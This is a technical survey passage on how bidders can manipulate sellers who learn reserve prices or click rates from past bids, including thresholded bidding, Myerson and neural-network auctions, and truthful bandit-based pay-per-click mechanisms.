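When a seller's strongest bidder resembles none of the others, the others' bids are a poor guide to what that bidder would pay. The seller may then prefer to set this bidder's personal reserve from the bidder's own past bids, which lets the bidder control what the seller learns. The bidder can use a fixed rule to convert values into bids in every round. Over time, the distribution of recorded bids converges to the one an honest bidder with different values would have produced.

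More data does not correct this error, because an imitator bids by the same rule before and after the seller chooses the reserve. Additional bids only make the seller's estimate of the wrong distribution more precise. The shaded bids that defeated the histogram method were a crude version of this imitation. By contrast, a buyer who refuses acceptable prices during a test stops refusing when the test ends, and loses more by refusing when the test is longer. Most of the theory again assumes that bidders maximize their long-run average utility.

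### Virtual values

Suppose a bidder's bids have distribution function H and density h. If there are no rivals, a reserve of r earns r(1 − H(r)) per round. Raising r slightly brings in more from every bid above r but loses the sales at r itself, so revenue changes at the rate

1 − H(r) − r·h(r) = −h(r)·ψ(r), where ψ(b) = b − (1 − H(b))/h(b).

ψ(b) is the virtual value from Myerson's reserve formula, computed here from bids instead of values. If it is negative, the seller gains by raising the reserve past b. If it is zero, the change makes no difference. Virtual values also matter when there are rivals, because Myerson proved that the virtual values of a bidder's winning bids add up, on average, to what the bidder pays.

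An honest bidder with values uniform on [0,1] has virtual value 2v − 1, which is negative below the usual reserve of 1/2. To get a lower reserve, the bidder has to raise the virtual values of low bids to zero. This means making r(1 − H(r)) constant over a range of reserves. If the bid b(v) rises with the value v, a fraction 1 − F(v) of all bids are at least b(v), so b(v)·(1 − F(v)) must equal some constant. Choosing the constant so that the rule joins up with truthful bidding at a threshold t gives

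b(v) = t(1 − F(t))/(1 − F(v)) for v below t, and b(v) = v from t upwards.

*Thresholding at the monopoly price* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method under the name "thresholding the virtual value". The simplest choice of t is the reserve price that an honest bidder would face. Bidders need to know only their own distribution of values to use it.

### A lone bidder with uniform values

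With uniform values and t = 1/2, the rule is to bid 0.25/(1 − v) for values below 1/2 and v otherwise.

| Value | Bid | Share of bids at least this high | Revenue if the reserve equals this bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.313 | 80% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 60% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 20% | 0.16 |

Every reserve from 0.25 to 0.5 earns the seller 0.25. If the seller picks the lowest, the bidder buys in every round at 0.25. The bidder's average utility is then 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, twice the 0.125 that truthful bidding earns, and revenue is unchanged.

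This strategy involves overbidding. The bidder bids above the item's value whenever that value is below 0.5, and pays more than the item is worth when the value is below 0.25. These overpriced purchases cost the bidder an average of 0.031 per round. Purchases at values between 0.25 and 0.5, which an honest bidder would have missed, gain 0.031 and offset that loss. The net gain of 0.125 comes from values above 0.5, where the bidder now pays 0.25 instead of 0.50.

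The gain depends on how the seller chooses between equally profitable reserves. If the seller picks 0.5, the bidder buys only at values of at least 0.5 and earns 0.125, just as an honest bidder would. Theorists usually assume that the seller picks the lowest reserve, since it produces more sales for the same revenue. A bidder who doesn't want to rely on this can set the virtual value below the threshold to a small ε instead of zero:

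b(v) = (t − ε)(1 − F(t))/(1 − F(v)) + ε.

With ε = 0.01, the lowest bid is 0.255. A reserve of 0.255 earns the seller 0.255, compared with 0.25 from a reserve of 0.5, so the seller now strictly prefers the lower reserve. The bidder gives up only 0.005 per round.

A lone bidder can also choose a higher threshold. With t = 0.9, the reserve drops to 0.09 and the seller loses most of the revenue. A bidder with rivals has less freedom, because bidding too low means losing the auction.

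### One imitator and one honest rival

Suppose a seller runs a second-price auction with lazy reserves for two bidders with uniform values, and sets each bidder's reserve from that bidder's own bids. One bidder bids truthfully and the other uses a thresholded rule.

| Imitator's threshold | Imitator's reserve | Imitator's utility | Rival's utility | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (truthful) | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
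| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.132 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.147 | 0.095 | 0.360 |

A threshold of 0.5 raises the imitator's utility by nearly 60 percent without hurting anyone. The imitator's extra wins all come from rounds in which the item would otherwise have gone unsold, and total welfare rises from 0.583 to 0.632. The winning bids in those rounds have a virtual value of zero, so the imitator's average payment stays the same.

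The seller loses money only when the bidder goes further. The threshold that maximizes the bidder's utility here is about 0.80, the solution to 2t = −ln(1 − t), but finding it requires knowing how the rival bids. A bidder who knows nothing about the rival and uses 0.5 still gets about three quarters of the gain. The gain is smaller in some other cases. With log-normal values, a common model for advertising, the 2018 paper reports that the threshold that requires no knowledge of rivals raises utility by about 30 percent, from 0.791 to 1.025.

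Thresholded rules are not quite optimal. *How to Manipulate Truthful Prior-dependent Mechanisms?* (Tang and Zeng, 2016) derives the form of the best rule against a learned reserve. The bidder bids truthfully at high values, keeps the seller indifferent over a middle range, bids truthfully again at somewhat lower values, and makes a constant bid at the lowest values. In the two-bidder example, this rule improves on the best thresholded rule by only about 0.1 percent.

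The more complicated rule is also riskier, because it gives the seller's revenue curve several separate peaks. A seller who searches only near the current reserve might settle on the wrong one. Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019) found this problem while optimizing bidding rules numerically in *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*. In one of their examples with two nearly equal peaks, a tiny change in the rule could raise the lowest value at which the bidder can win from 0.18 to 0.58, reducing the bidder's utility from 0.14 to 0.09. With a thresholded rule and a small ε, revenue rises steadily as the reserve falls towards the lowest bid, so even a local search leads the seller there.

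### When every bidder chooses a distribution

Tang and Zeng study what happens when all the bidders imitate different distributions of values. In their model, the seller first announces how the auction will depend on the bidders' distributions. Each bidder then chooses a distribution to show and bids consistently with it. Tang and Zeng leave out the learning process and model only the outcome where it would settle. If the seller ignores the distributions, as in a plain second-price auction, showing the true one is a weakly dominant strategy.

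The Myerson auction maximizes revenue when the seller knows every bidder's distribution, and its rules depend on those distributions. The seller converts each bid into its virtual value, sells to the bidder with the highest positive virtual value, and charges the lowest bid with which that bidder would still have won. For honest bidders with the same uniform distribution, this is a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2. The auction works quite differently when a bidder imitates another distribution.

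Suppose one of two uniform bidders is honest and the other always bids the same tiny amount, whatever their value. The seller concludes that the second bidder's value, and therefore their virtual value, is always that amount. The honest bidder's virtual value is negative half the time, and in those rounds the second bidder gets the item for almost nothing. The second bidder earns an average of 1/4 per round, three times what they would earn by bidding truthfully. The honest bidder wins the other rounds at a price of about 1/2, so average revenue per round falls from 5/12 to about 1/4.

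If both bidders are strategic, each has to show a higher virtual value than the other to win. Tang and Zeng prove that this is equivalent to a first-price auction. In the Myerson auction, the bidder with the highest virtual value wins, and a bidder's payments equal, on average, the virtual values they won with, so choosing a virtual value to show is the same problem as choosing a first-price bid.

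With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the equilibrium first-price bid is v/2, so each bidder shows a virtual value of v/2. They can do this by bidding (v + 1)/4, which makes their bids uniform between 1/4 and 1/2. Compared with truthful bidding, revenue falls from 5/12 to 1/3, and each bidder's utility doubles from 1/12 to 1/6. The seller earns the same revenue as in a second-price auction without a reserve, and so gains nothing by trying to learn the best auction.

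The same happens for any number of bidders with identical distributions, but the seller loses a smaller share of revenue as the number of bidders grows. For uniform values, the seller earns 80 percent of Myerson's benchmark revenue with two bidders, 94 percent with three and 98 percent with four. When the bidders' distributions differ, Tang and Zeng cannot say in general whether the seller earns more from the Myerson auction or a plain second-price auction, because the first-price equilibrium is then unknown.

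They obtain a similar result for second-price auctions with learned reserves if bidders are limited to regular bid distributions. With two uniform bidders, a bidder with value v bids truthfully when v is above 3/4 and bids 3/(16(1 − v)) when it is below. The reserve falls to 3/16 and revenue is again 1/3. Nedelec and colleagues (2018) independently reached the same conclusion for thresholded rules and proved that the symmetric equilibrium among such rules is unique.

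If bidders can imitate any distribution, Tang and Zeng find no symmetric equilibrium when values are distributed continuously from zero upward. Each bidder's best rule is to make the same lowest bid for a range of low values. These bids lower the reserve, but winning with one usually costs more than the item is worth to the bidder. Each bidder would therefore prefer to bid slightly less than the others at these low values and let them win.

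### Attacks on neural-network auctions

Sellers can also train a neural network to design the auction. MyersonNet, for example, learns to convert bids into virtual values. The network always produces an auction that is truthful in a single round, but it is trained as if past bids were the bidders' true values.

Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, tested whether a bidder could exploit this without knowing the seller's algorithm. Their simulated bidder tries slightly different bidding rules, lets the seller train on the resulting bids, sees how much utility each rule earns, and shifts towards the more profitable ones. The rivals bid their true values, and all bidders' values are drawn from uniform distributions. The table gives the strategic bidder's utility, then the seller's revenue.

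| Bidders | Truthful | Bidding a fixed fraction of value | Thresholded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 / 0.417 | 0.169 / 0.304 | 0.181 / 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.057 / 0.530 | 0.100 / 0.460 | 0.115 / 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.040 / 0.612 | 0.064 / 0.570 | 0.069 / 0.587 |

The thresholded rule is better than proportional shading for both the bidder and the seller because fewer items go unsold. With two bidders, the strategic bidder earns 0.181, more than the 0.167 it would earn in a second-price auction with no reserve, because the network rejects many of the honest rival's low bids. This is still well below the 0.25 that a constant bid near zero would earn against an exact Myerson auction.

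The attack also works when the seller offers several items, a setting in which nobody has a general formula for the best auction. RegretNet is a network designed for such sales. When it ran an auction of two items between two bidders with uniform values, a bidder roughly doubled their utility, from 0.149 to 0.306, just by shading every bid, and revenue fell by 21 percent. The size of the threat depends heavily on the market. With exponential values, the bidder gained only 13 percent and the seller lost 2.5 percent.

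In these simulations, the seller repeatedly trains a new network while the bidder experiments. A real bidder would have to wait for the seller to update the auction after each trial, and would need to know when the update was complete. Nedelec and colleagues leave that problem for later work.

In a later simulation, everyone learns at the same time. Hu, Han and colleagues (2024) prove in *Applying Opponent Modeling for Automatic Bidding in Online Repeated Auctions* that bidders who adjust their rules only to do better in the current auction end up bidding truthfully. This makes sense because the network's auction is truthful at every moment. To find a profitable imitation, bidding software has to predict how its bids will change the seller's network.

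A bidder using Hu and colleagues' algorithm imitates a different distribution of values by simulating the seller's training. Against an honest rival, the bidder earns 0.20 per round, compared with 0.09 using ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a strategy by trial and error. Against a rival who always bids (v + 1)/4, the bidder earns 0.16 with the algorithm and 0.09 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The bidder does not know the rival's values but sees all the bids and the settings of the seller's network, far more than advertising exchanges normally disclose.

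Simpler bidding software can leave the seller worse off. If both bidders can only bid a fixed fraction of their value, Hu and colleagues calculate that the equilibrium fraction is 5/14, or about 36 percent. Every payment shrinks in the same proportion, and revenue falls to 0.149, less than half the 1/3 the seller earns when bidders can use any rule that raises bids with value. Each bidder earns 0.217 instead of 1/6. With more flexible software, each could win extra items by raising only their low bids, and this competition would restore some of the revenue.

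### Exploration and sampling error

Imitation could become unprofitable if the seller explored for enough rounds before using the information in the bids. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (Calauzènes, Perchet and colleagues, 2019) studies a seller who runs second-price auctions without a learned reserve price for a share α of all rounds, then sets the reserve from the bids. The bidder has to use the same bidding rule in both phases, because real sellers keep updating their estimates and would notice a change.

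During exploration, imitation brings no benefit and makes the bidder overpay for some items. Calauzènes and colleagues prove that there is a critical value of α above which truthful bidding is better. In the example with one honest rival and a threshold of 0.5, a bidder who imitates loses about 0.004 in each exploration round and gains about 0.048 in each later round. The seller would have to spend about 93 percent of all rounds exploring to make truthful bidding the better choice.

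Sampling error is a more immediate concern for the bidder. An exactly flat revenue curve looks bumpy when the seller estimates it from a limited number of bids, and the highest bump might be near 0.5. The bidder can again add a small ε, which tilts the curve enough to outweigh the bumps. With n bids, ε has to be somewhat larger than 1/√n.

For uniform values, a million bids and ε = 0.03, Calauzènes and colleagues' bound implies that, with probability at least 95 percent, the seller will exclude at most the lowest 4.5 percent of the bidder's values. This ε reduces a lone bidder's gain of 0.125 per round by about 0.015. With more data, the seller's estimates improve and its response becomes more predictable, so the bidder can use a smaller ε and keep more of the gain.

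### Detection and commitment

The seller cannot prove imitation from the bids alone, since an honest bidder could have values with exactly that distribution. A revenue curve that is flat from 0.25 to 0.5 would look suspicious, and so would a sudden change in a bidder's bidding pattern. To confirm the suspicion, the seller would need separate evidence of what the items are worth to the bidder, such as the sales an advertisement generates.

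A seller who learned the bidder's true values still could not use them to find a better reserve while the bidder kept following the same rule, because revenue at any given reserve depends only on the bids. In the example with a threshold of 0.8, the imitator's personal reserve of 0.16 already earns as much as any other. To earn more, the seller would have to give the bidder a reason to change the rule.

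A permanent reserve of 0.5 would do this because imitation could no longer lower it. The outcome depends on who commits first. A seller who promises to set the best reserve for whatever distribution the bids show lets the bidder move first by choosing that distribution. In their 2021 survey, Nedelec and colleagues add that relative patience also matters, because a bidder who cannot wait for the seller to update the reserve gains nothing from imitation. But to choose the right permanent reserve, the seller must already know the true distribution of values, which the seller was supposed to learn from the bids.

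Switching to a more sophisticated auction can make imitation more profitable. If the seller replaces lazy reserves with the Myerson auction, the bidder with a threshold of 0.5 and one honest rival earns 0.146 instead of 0.132. Eager reserves have the same effect. In both cases the seller rules out the rival's bids below 1/2, so the imitator faces less competition at low values. With first-price payments, bidders would need new bidding rules because an imitator would have to pay its inflated bids.

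Deng, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms*, look for auctions that use reported distributions but still make honesty optimal. They start with an auction that is truthful without knowledge of the distributions, such as a plain second-price auction, and add an entry fee for each bidder that depends only on the distributions the other bidders report. A bidder whose own report implies an expected utility above the fee pays it and takes part. The seller excludes the rest but still uses their bids to work out what the remaining bidders win and pay, so nobody gains by reporting a distribution that raises a rival's fee enough to exclude them.

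Because bidders can't affect their own fees, they do best by reporting their true distribution. If all bidders have the same distribution, the seller can use these fees to collect all the welfare, without the estimation error in Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's entrance fees.

When bidders differ, the others' reports are a poor guide to what a bidder would pay to enter. So Deng and colleagues multiply the expected highest value among the others by a randomly chosen factor, hoping the result falls just below the bidder's expected utility. For two bidders with arbitrary distributions, one version guarantees revenue of at least the smaller of 1/48 of the maximum welfare and twice the revenue of a plain second-price auction. They also prove that their general guarantee is within a constant factor of the best any such mechanism can offer.

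## Bidding while the auction is still learning click rates

A search engine that charges advertisers per click has to know how often users will click on each ad, and the bids don't contain that information. Suppose there is one ad space. The search engine scores each advertiser by multiplying the bid per click by the estimated click rate, and shows the ad with the highest score. If the user clicks, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is the runner-up's score divided by the winner's estimated click rate. For example, if A bids 1 with an estimated rate of 0.2, and B bids 3 with an estimated rate of 0.05, their scores are 0.20 and 0.15, so A wins and pays 0.75 per click.

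While the click-rate estimates stay fixed, this is a second-price auction and truthful bidding is optimal. That changes once the seller updates the estimates, because the bids determine which advertisers' clicks the seller sees.

### Buying a better estimate

Suppose an advertiser's value per click is 1 and users would click on the ad 20 percent of the time, but the seller's estimate is 5 percent, perhaps because it dates from an older version of the ad. If a rival has a score of 0.1, the advertiser's truthful bid scores only 0.05 and loses. Because the seller never shows the ad, the estimate never improves.

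A bid of 2.1 scores 0.105 and wins. The price per click is 0.1/0.05 = 2, twice what a click is worth, so the advertiser loses an average of 0.2 per round. If the seller corrects the estimate after 100 rounds, the total loss is 20. A truthful bid then scores 0.2, the price per click falls to 0.50, and the advertiser earns an average of 0.1 per round. Over 1,000 rounds the advertiser makes 900 × 0.1 − 20 = 70, compared with nothing from bidding truthfully throughout. If the advertiser discounts each successive round by a factor γ and many rounds remain, overbidding is profitable when 0.2·(1 − γ¹⁰⁰) < 0.1·γ¹⁰⁰, which requires γ to exceed about 0.996.

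Unlike most of the manipulations described so far, this one helps the seller. If the rival bids truthfully and has an accurate score, revenue is 0.05 per round before the overbidding, 0.40 during it and 0.10 afterwards. Welfare doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per round because the better ad now wins. Only the rival is worse off, by 0.05 per round.

The cost of raising the estimate depends on how many past showings it is based on. Suppose the seller updates the estimate after every showing, and the 0.05 comes from 5 clicks in 100 showings. About 50 more showings raise the estimate to 0.1, after which a truthful bid is enough to win. The advertiser loses about 3 on those showings. If the 0.05 comes from 50 clicks in 1,000 showings, the advertiser needs about 500 more showings and loses about 32. An advertiser who was sure of the true rate would do better in an auction that also accepted bids per showing,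 where a bid of 0.2 would win immediately at a price of 0.1.

An advertiser can also profit from the tactic in *Auctions Meet Bandits* of bidding low to expose an overrated newcomer. Suppose an established advertiser has value 1 and a click rate of 0.3. The newcomer also bids 1, and the seller estimates the newcomer's click rate at 0.25 when it is really 0.1. The established advertiser earns only 0.05 per round by winning. Deliberately losing for 50 rounds costs it 2.5, but if the seller then corrects the estimate, it earns 0.20 per round instead of 0.05 and recovers the cost in 17 rounds.

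Overbidding can be worthwhile even for an advertiser who knows no more than the seller. Li, Mahdian and McAfee, in *Value of Learning in Sponsored Search Auctions*, study an advertiser and a seller who start with the same beliefs about the click rate and update them by Bayes' rule. Let λ be the current estimate, v the value per click, p the rival's score, and Δ the expected increase in the advertiser's future utility from seeing whether one more showing leads to a click. Winning is worth vλ − p now and γΔ later, so the advertiser wants to win whenever p is below vλ + γΔ. The bid that achieves this is

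b = v + γΔ/λ.

Li and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative, so the best bid is never below the advertiser's value. The seller also sees the click and adjusts the price, but the advertiser can always adjust the next bid to keep the same score as before. That bid wins the same rounds and earns the same profit on average, so the new information can't make the advertiser worse off on average.

Suppose the click rate is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, so the estimate is 0.1, and the rival's score is always 0.11. An advertiser with value 1 who bids truthfully never wins. Overbidding to win one showing loses 0.01 on average, but has a one in ten chance of producing a click, which would prove that the rate is 0.2 and make each later round worth 0.09. With γ = 0.9 and a long horizon, that chance is worth 0.081 today, more than the 0.01 loss.

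The seller can remove much of this incentive by paying for the exploration itself. In Li and colleagues' practical version, the score for a single ad space is

b·(λ + C·√(λ/m)),

where m is the number of times the seller has shown the ad and C is a constant. With C = 3, an estimate of 0.05 from 100 showings gives a truthful bid of 1 a score of 0.117. This beats the rival's 0.1 (assuming the rival is so well established that its own bonus is negligible), and the price per click is 0.85, less than the click is worth. If the estimate comes from 1,000 showings, the score is only 0.071 and the ad remains shut out.

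A bonus exactly equal to the value of learning would remove the reason to overbid, but it is very hard to compute, and the simple version has no proof of truthfulness over all rounds. Bonuses may not cost the seller anything, however. Ads that have appeared less often get larger bonuses, which raises the price that leading advertisers pay. In Li and colleagues' simulations with real advertisers' data, revenue rose even in the short term.

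### Payments that depend on unseen clicks

A bandit algorithm such as UCB ("upper confidence bound") adds a bonus for uncertainty to each ad's estimated click rate. It shows the ad with the highest product of bid and this optimistic estimate, and its regret over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins consider advertisers who bid only once, at the start, and ask whether any payments could make such an algorithm truthful for every possible table of clicks.

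If the seller could see the whole table, the answer would be simple. Let C(x) be the number of clicks an advertiser would receive with a bid of x, given the other bids. Truthful payments exist if C never falls as x rises, and an advertiser who bids b must then pay

b·C(b) − ∫₀ᵇ C(x) dx,

if a bid of zero costs nothing. In other words, the price of each click is the lowest bid that would have secured it. Suppose an advertiser bids 1 and receives ten clicks, but would have received four with any bid between 0.2 and 0.5, and none with a lower bid. Four clicks then cost 0.2 each and six cost 0.5 each, for a total of 3.8.

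To calculate this, the seller has to know what would have happened after a lower bid. A two-round example shows why that may be impossible. Suppose B bids 1 and the seller shows the higher bidder in round 1. If A wins round 1, the seller shows A again in round 2. If B wins round 1 and the user clicks, the seller shows B again. If B wins and the user doesn't click, the seller shows A in round 2 if A bid at least 0.5.

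Suppose A bids 2 and receives a click in both rounds. If the round-1 user would have clicked on B's ad, A needed a bid above 1 to get either click and should pay 2. If that user would not have clicked, A could have had the second click for 0.5 and should pay only 1.5. The seller showed A's ad in round 1, so it can't tell which payment is correct.

With either payment, advertiser A can sometimes gain by bidding untruthfully. Suppose the seller always charges 2 and the user would have ignored B's ad. If A's value is 1.1, it earns 0.2 by bidding truthfully but 0.6 by bidding 0.9 and getting only the second click. Now suppose the seller always charges 1.5 and the user would have clicked on B's ad. If A's value is 0.9, it earns nothing by bidding truthfully but 0.3 by bidding above 1.

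Babaioff and colleagues identify exactly which allocation rules avoid this problem. A round is *influential*, for a given table of clicks, if changing the user's response in that round could change which ad the seller shows later. A rule is *exploration-separated* if bids never affect which ad the seller shows in an influential round. It is *pointwise monotone* if an advertiser who raises their bid keeps every round they would have won at the lower bid. In the example, round 1 is influential but goes to the higher bidder, so the rule is not exploration-separated.

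A theorem for auctions with two advertisers states that payments can make a deterministic allocation rule truthful if and only if the rule is pointwise monotone and exploration-separated. The theorem assumes that multiplying every bid by the same positive number doesn't change the allocation, that advertisers never receive money or pay more than their bid per click, and that the rule doesn't behave differently at isolated bids such as exact ties.

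Pointwise monotonicity is necessary because the seller only sees clicks on the ads it shows. Suppose A would win round 5 with a low bid but lose it to B with a higher one. A's payment at the higher bid would then depend on whether the user in round 5 would have clicked on A's ad, which the seller can't know because it showed B's ad in that round.

The argument for separation generalizes the two-round example. Suppose B's click in an early round affects whether A appears later, and A can win the early round by bidding more. A's payment at the higher bid then depends on whether B's ad would have been clicked, which the seller didn't observe. Pointwise monotonicity ensures that B's click affects A's later appearances in the same direction at every lower bid, so the effects can't cancel out in the payment formula.

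Conversely, if a rule is exploration-separated, every click that affects later decisions comes from a round in which the seller would have shown the same ad regardless of the bids. The seller can therefore simulate the auction with any lower bid and calculate the exact payment.

With more than two advertisers, truthfulness requires slightly less than it does with two. If a round influences an advertiser's later showings, that advertiser must not be able to change whose ad is shown in that round by bidding more, but other advertisers may be able to. The lower bound on regret here also assumes that one advertiser's bid cannot move a round from a second advertiser to a third. Babaioff and colleagues leave open whether mechanisms that violate this assumption could achieve lower regret.

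### The cost of separating exploration

The simplest exploration-separated mechanism explores first and then commits to one ad. The seller shows each of k ads N times for free and counts the clicks. The advertiser with the highest product of bid and click count wins all the remaining rounds. For each later click, it pays the runner-up's product divided by its own click count from the free rounds. If A bids 1 and gets 20 clicks, while B bids 0.5 and gets 30, A wins by 20 to 15 and pays 0.75 per click. The click counts don't depend on the bids, so truthful bidding is optimal by Vickrey's argument.

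The regret calculation is the same as for the explore-first bandit algorithm, but with k options. If no value exceeds 1, exploration adds at most kN to regret, and a wrong choice afterwards adds about T/√N, ignoring logarithms. The best N is near (T/k)^(2/3), which gives regret of order k^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

No exploration-separated rule can improve on the exponent. Suppose two ads both have a click rate of 1/2 and the seller explores for N rounds. One of the ads appears in at least half of those rounds. If that ad's advertiser has value 1/2 per click and the other has value 1, each showing of the less valuable ad reduces expected welfare by 1/4, for a total loss of at least N/8. The seller can't shift exploration towards the more valuable ad, because bids must not affect exploration.

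Now suppose both values are 1, but one ad has a click rate of 1/2 and the other 1/2 + ε. The seller needs about 1/ε² showings to tell them apart. With far fewer, it shows the worse ad in a constant share of rounds and loses about εT. Let ε be T^(−1/3), so that 1/ε² and εT are both T^(2/3). The seller then loses about T^(2/3) in the earlier case if it explores for about T^(2/3) rounds, and about the same amount in this case if it explores for far fewer.

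An ordinary bandit algorithm avoids this dilemma by taking bids into account as it learns. When the ads differ greatly in value per showing, it soon stops showing the worse one. It compares ads for a long time only when they are nearly equal, so each showing of the worse ad loses only a small amount, ε. Comparing them for 1/ε² rounds therefore loses about 1/ε, while never identifying the better ad loses at most εT over T rounds. The smaller of these two losses is greatest when ε is 1/√T, which gives a regret of √T.

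The difference is even larger when one ad is clearly the best, because UCB's regret then grows only logarithmically with T. A separated rule can't use the bids to determine whether the choice is easy, so it has to explore long enough for a near-tie. If its worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3), its regret in easy cases also grows almost that fast.

A parallel result holds for revenue. In *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, Devanur and Kakade (2009) compare the seller's revenue with that of a second-price auction that knows the true click rates. If two ads are worth 0.3 and 0.2 per showing, this benchmark earns 0.2 per round. The smallest possible shortfall for a truthful mechanism is again of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and they call the extra factor of T^(1/6) the "price of truthfulness". They prove the lower bound for two bidders, and it still holds if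 the auction fails to be truthful for a small constant share of click tables.

The winner's price depends on the runner-up's click rate, but an algorithm that settles quickly on the best ad rarely shows the runner-up, so the seller gets little data on that rate. Devanur and Kakade's mechanism therefore also starts with free exploration. The seller then fixes an optimistic estimate of each ad's click rate and uses these estimates to rank and price all later bids. Advertisers may change their bids in every round, but they can't affect the estimates, so truthful bidding remains optimal over the whole auction.

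The lower bound doesn't apply if advertisers consider only the current round. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Liaw and Zhou, 2024) obtains revenue regret of order √T in this case. *Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (2023) obtains the same order of regret when click rates vary with context.

Feng and colleagues find that the seller's regret can be negative if values never change and one ad is clearly the best. This can happen because an optimistic algorithm tends to overrate the runner-up, which raises the price the winner pays. They also achieve negative regret against forward-looking advertisers in this case, using a different algorithm.

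Most search pages have several ad spaces, and users click more on ads near the top. Gatti, Lazaric and colleagues show in *Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi–Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities* (2014) that regret of order T^(2/3) is still possible if only the ads' quality is unknown. If the seller instead knows the ads' quality but not how much attention each position gets, any mechanism that is truthful for every table of clicks has regret proportional to T.

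The seller already knows the best order for the ads, but setting payments is again difficult because the price of the top position depends on how many clicks the same ad would have received lower down. Gatti and colleagues eliminate the regret by requiring truthful bidding to be optimal only on average.

### Random bids in place of unseen clicks

In *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins get around the problem of unseen clicks by having the seller occasionally lower a bid at random and observe what happens. Their method works with any allocation rule under which a higher bid never reduces an advertiser's clicks. The seller chooses a small probability q and proceeds as follows:

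1. For each advertiser separately, the seller keeps the bid b with probability 1 − q. Otherwise, the seller draws u uniformly from [0,1] and replaces b with b·u^(1/(1−q)).
2. The seller runs the whole auction once, using the modified bids.
3. An advertiser whose bid stayed the same pays b for every click. An advertiser whose bid the seller lowered pays nothing and receives b·(1/q − 1) for every click.

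The method works because the payment formula subtracts an integral over all lower bids, and a single randomly chosen lower bid gives an unbiased estimate of that integral. The seller samples a lower bid with probability q, so it divides the estimate by q to get the right average. The exponent 1/(1 − q) makes a small correction because lowering bids at random also changes how many clicks an advertiser expects at each bid.

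Suppose an advertiser with value 1 would receive ten clicks with any bid of at least 0.5 and none with a lower bid. The usual payment would be 5. With q = 0.01, the advertiser pays 10 in 99 percent of auctions and earns no profit. In about 0.5 percent of auctions, the seller lowers the bid but keeps it above 0.5, and the advertiser gets the ten clicks and receives 990 from the seller. In the remaining 0.5 percent, the advertiser gets no clicks and pays nothing. The average payment is about 4.98, close to the usual 5.

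With this method, a truthful mechanism can achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins set q = 1/T. If there are n advertisers with values of at most 1, the random changes then reduce total welfare by at most n over the whole auction. But over a million rounds, a rebate could be almost a million times the total amount the advertiser bid for their clicks.

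Setting q = 1/√T instead keeps regret at order √T for a fixed number of advertisers and reduces the largest rebate to about 1,000 times that amount, but regret is no longer logarithmic when one ad is clearly the best. Wilkens and Sivan proved in 2012, according to Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, that no method that works for every monotone rule can achieve a better worst-case trade-off between lost welfare and variable payments. A method designed for one rule might still do better.

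Even with such variable payments, a truthful advertiser never pays more than the clicks are worth. With n advertisers and T rounds, an earlier construction by Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins could charge up to (4n)^T times the bid, which is over a billion times the bid for two advertisers and ten rounds.

The seller takes on more of the risk and could lose money in an auction with a large rebate, though running many independent auctions would spread that risk. Advertisers may also find the scheme hard to trust because most would never receive a rebate, and an auction without rebates looks exactly like a first-price auction, in which truthful bidding earns nothing.

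The resulting truthfulness is also weaker, because it holds only on average over the seller's random choices. Randomization alone doesn't avoid the T^(2/3) bound. A seller who picks at random among truthful, exploration-separated mechanisms still has regret of at least that order.

If the seller uses UCB, truthful bidding is optimal only when payoffs are also averaged over users' clicks. Suppose two advertisers compete for two rounds, and users would ignore either ad in the first round but click on either in the second. After the first round, UCB's click-rate estimate is lower for the ad that was ignored than for the one that wasn't shown, so the advertiser who lost that round may win the second. An advertiser can therefore get more clicks by bidding less.

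To prevent this, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins designed an allocation rule called NewCB. The seller assigns rounds to the advertisers in turn and estimates each ad's click rate only from the clicks in its own assigned rounds. The seller drops an ad once its highest plausible value per showing falls below another ad's lowest plausible value. The dropped ad's rounds go to a remaining ad, but the seller ignores the clicks from those extra rounds.

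With NewCB, a higher bid never leads to fewer clicks, whatever users do, and regret is still of order √T. If the seller also changes bids at random, truthful bidding is optimal for every table of clicks, on average over the seller's random choices alone. NewCB itself is deterministic, which confirms that the obstacle for deterministic mechanisms is calculating the payments.

### Freezing the payments

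A mechanism can also avoid large rebates if it allows some gain from misreporting. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) takes this approach in a procurement auction, where a platform buys from producers who each report a cost once, at the start. The main example is a grid operator that buys services such as reserve power. The value of each producer's service depends on the context, such as the weather, and the platform learns about that value only by selecting the producer. Welfare is the value of the selected service minus its cost, and the platform can buy nothing.

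For the first M rounds, the platform selects producers without regard to their reported costs and pays each the maximum possible cost of 1. It estimates the services' values from the results and freezes these estimates for calculating later payments. It then selects producers with UCB, using a separate set of estimates that it keeps updating. Each selected producer receives the highest cost they could have reported and still been selected under the frozen estimates.

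Suppose the frozen estimates are 0.8 for producer A and 0.7 for producer B, and B reports a cost of 0.4. Buying from B would create a surplus of 0.3, so A's payment is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, whatever cost A reports.

A's report can't affect this payment, but it still affects how often the platform selects A. If the frozen estimate for A was 0.84 and the true value is 0.80, A's payment is 0.54. Once UCB has learned the true values, it selects A only for reports below 0.50. If A's cost is 0.52 and it reports truthfully, the platform will rarely select it, but if it reports 0.49, it wins and earns 0.02 per round. The incentive to lie comes mainly from errors in the frozen estimates.

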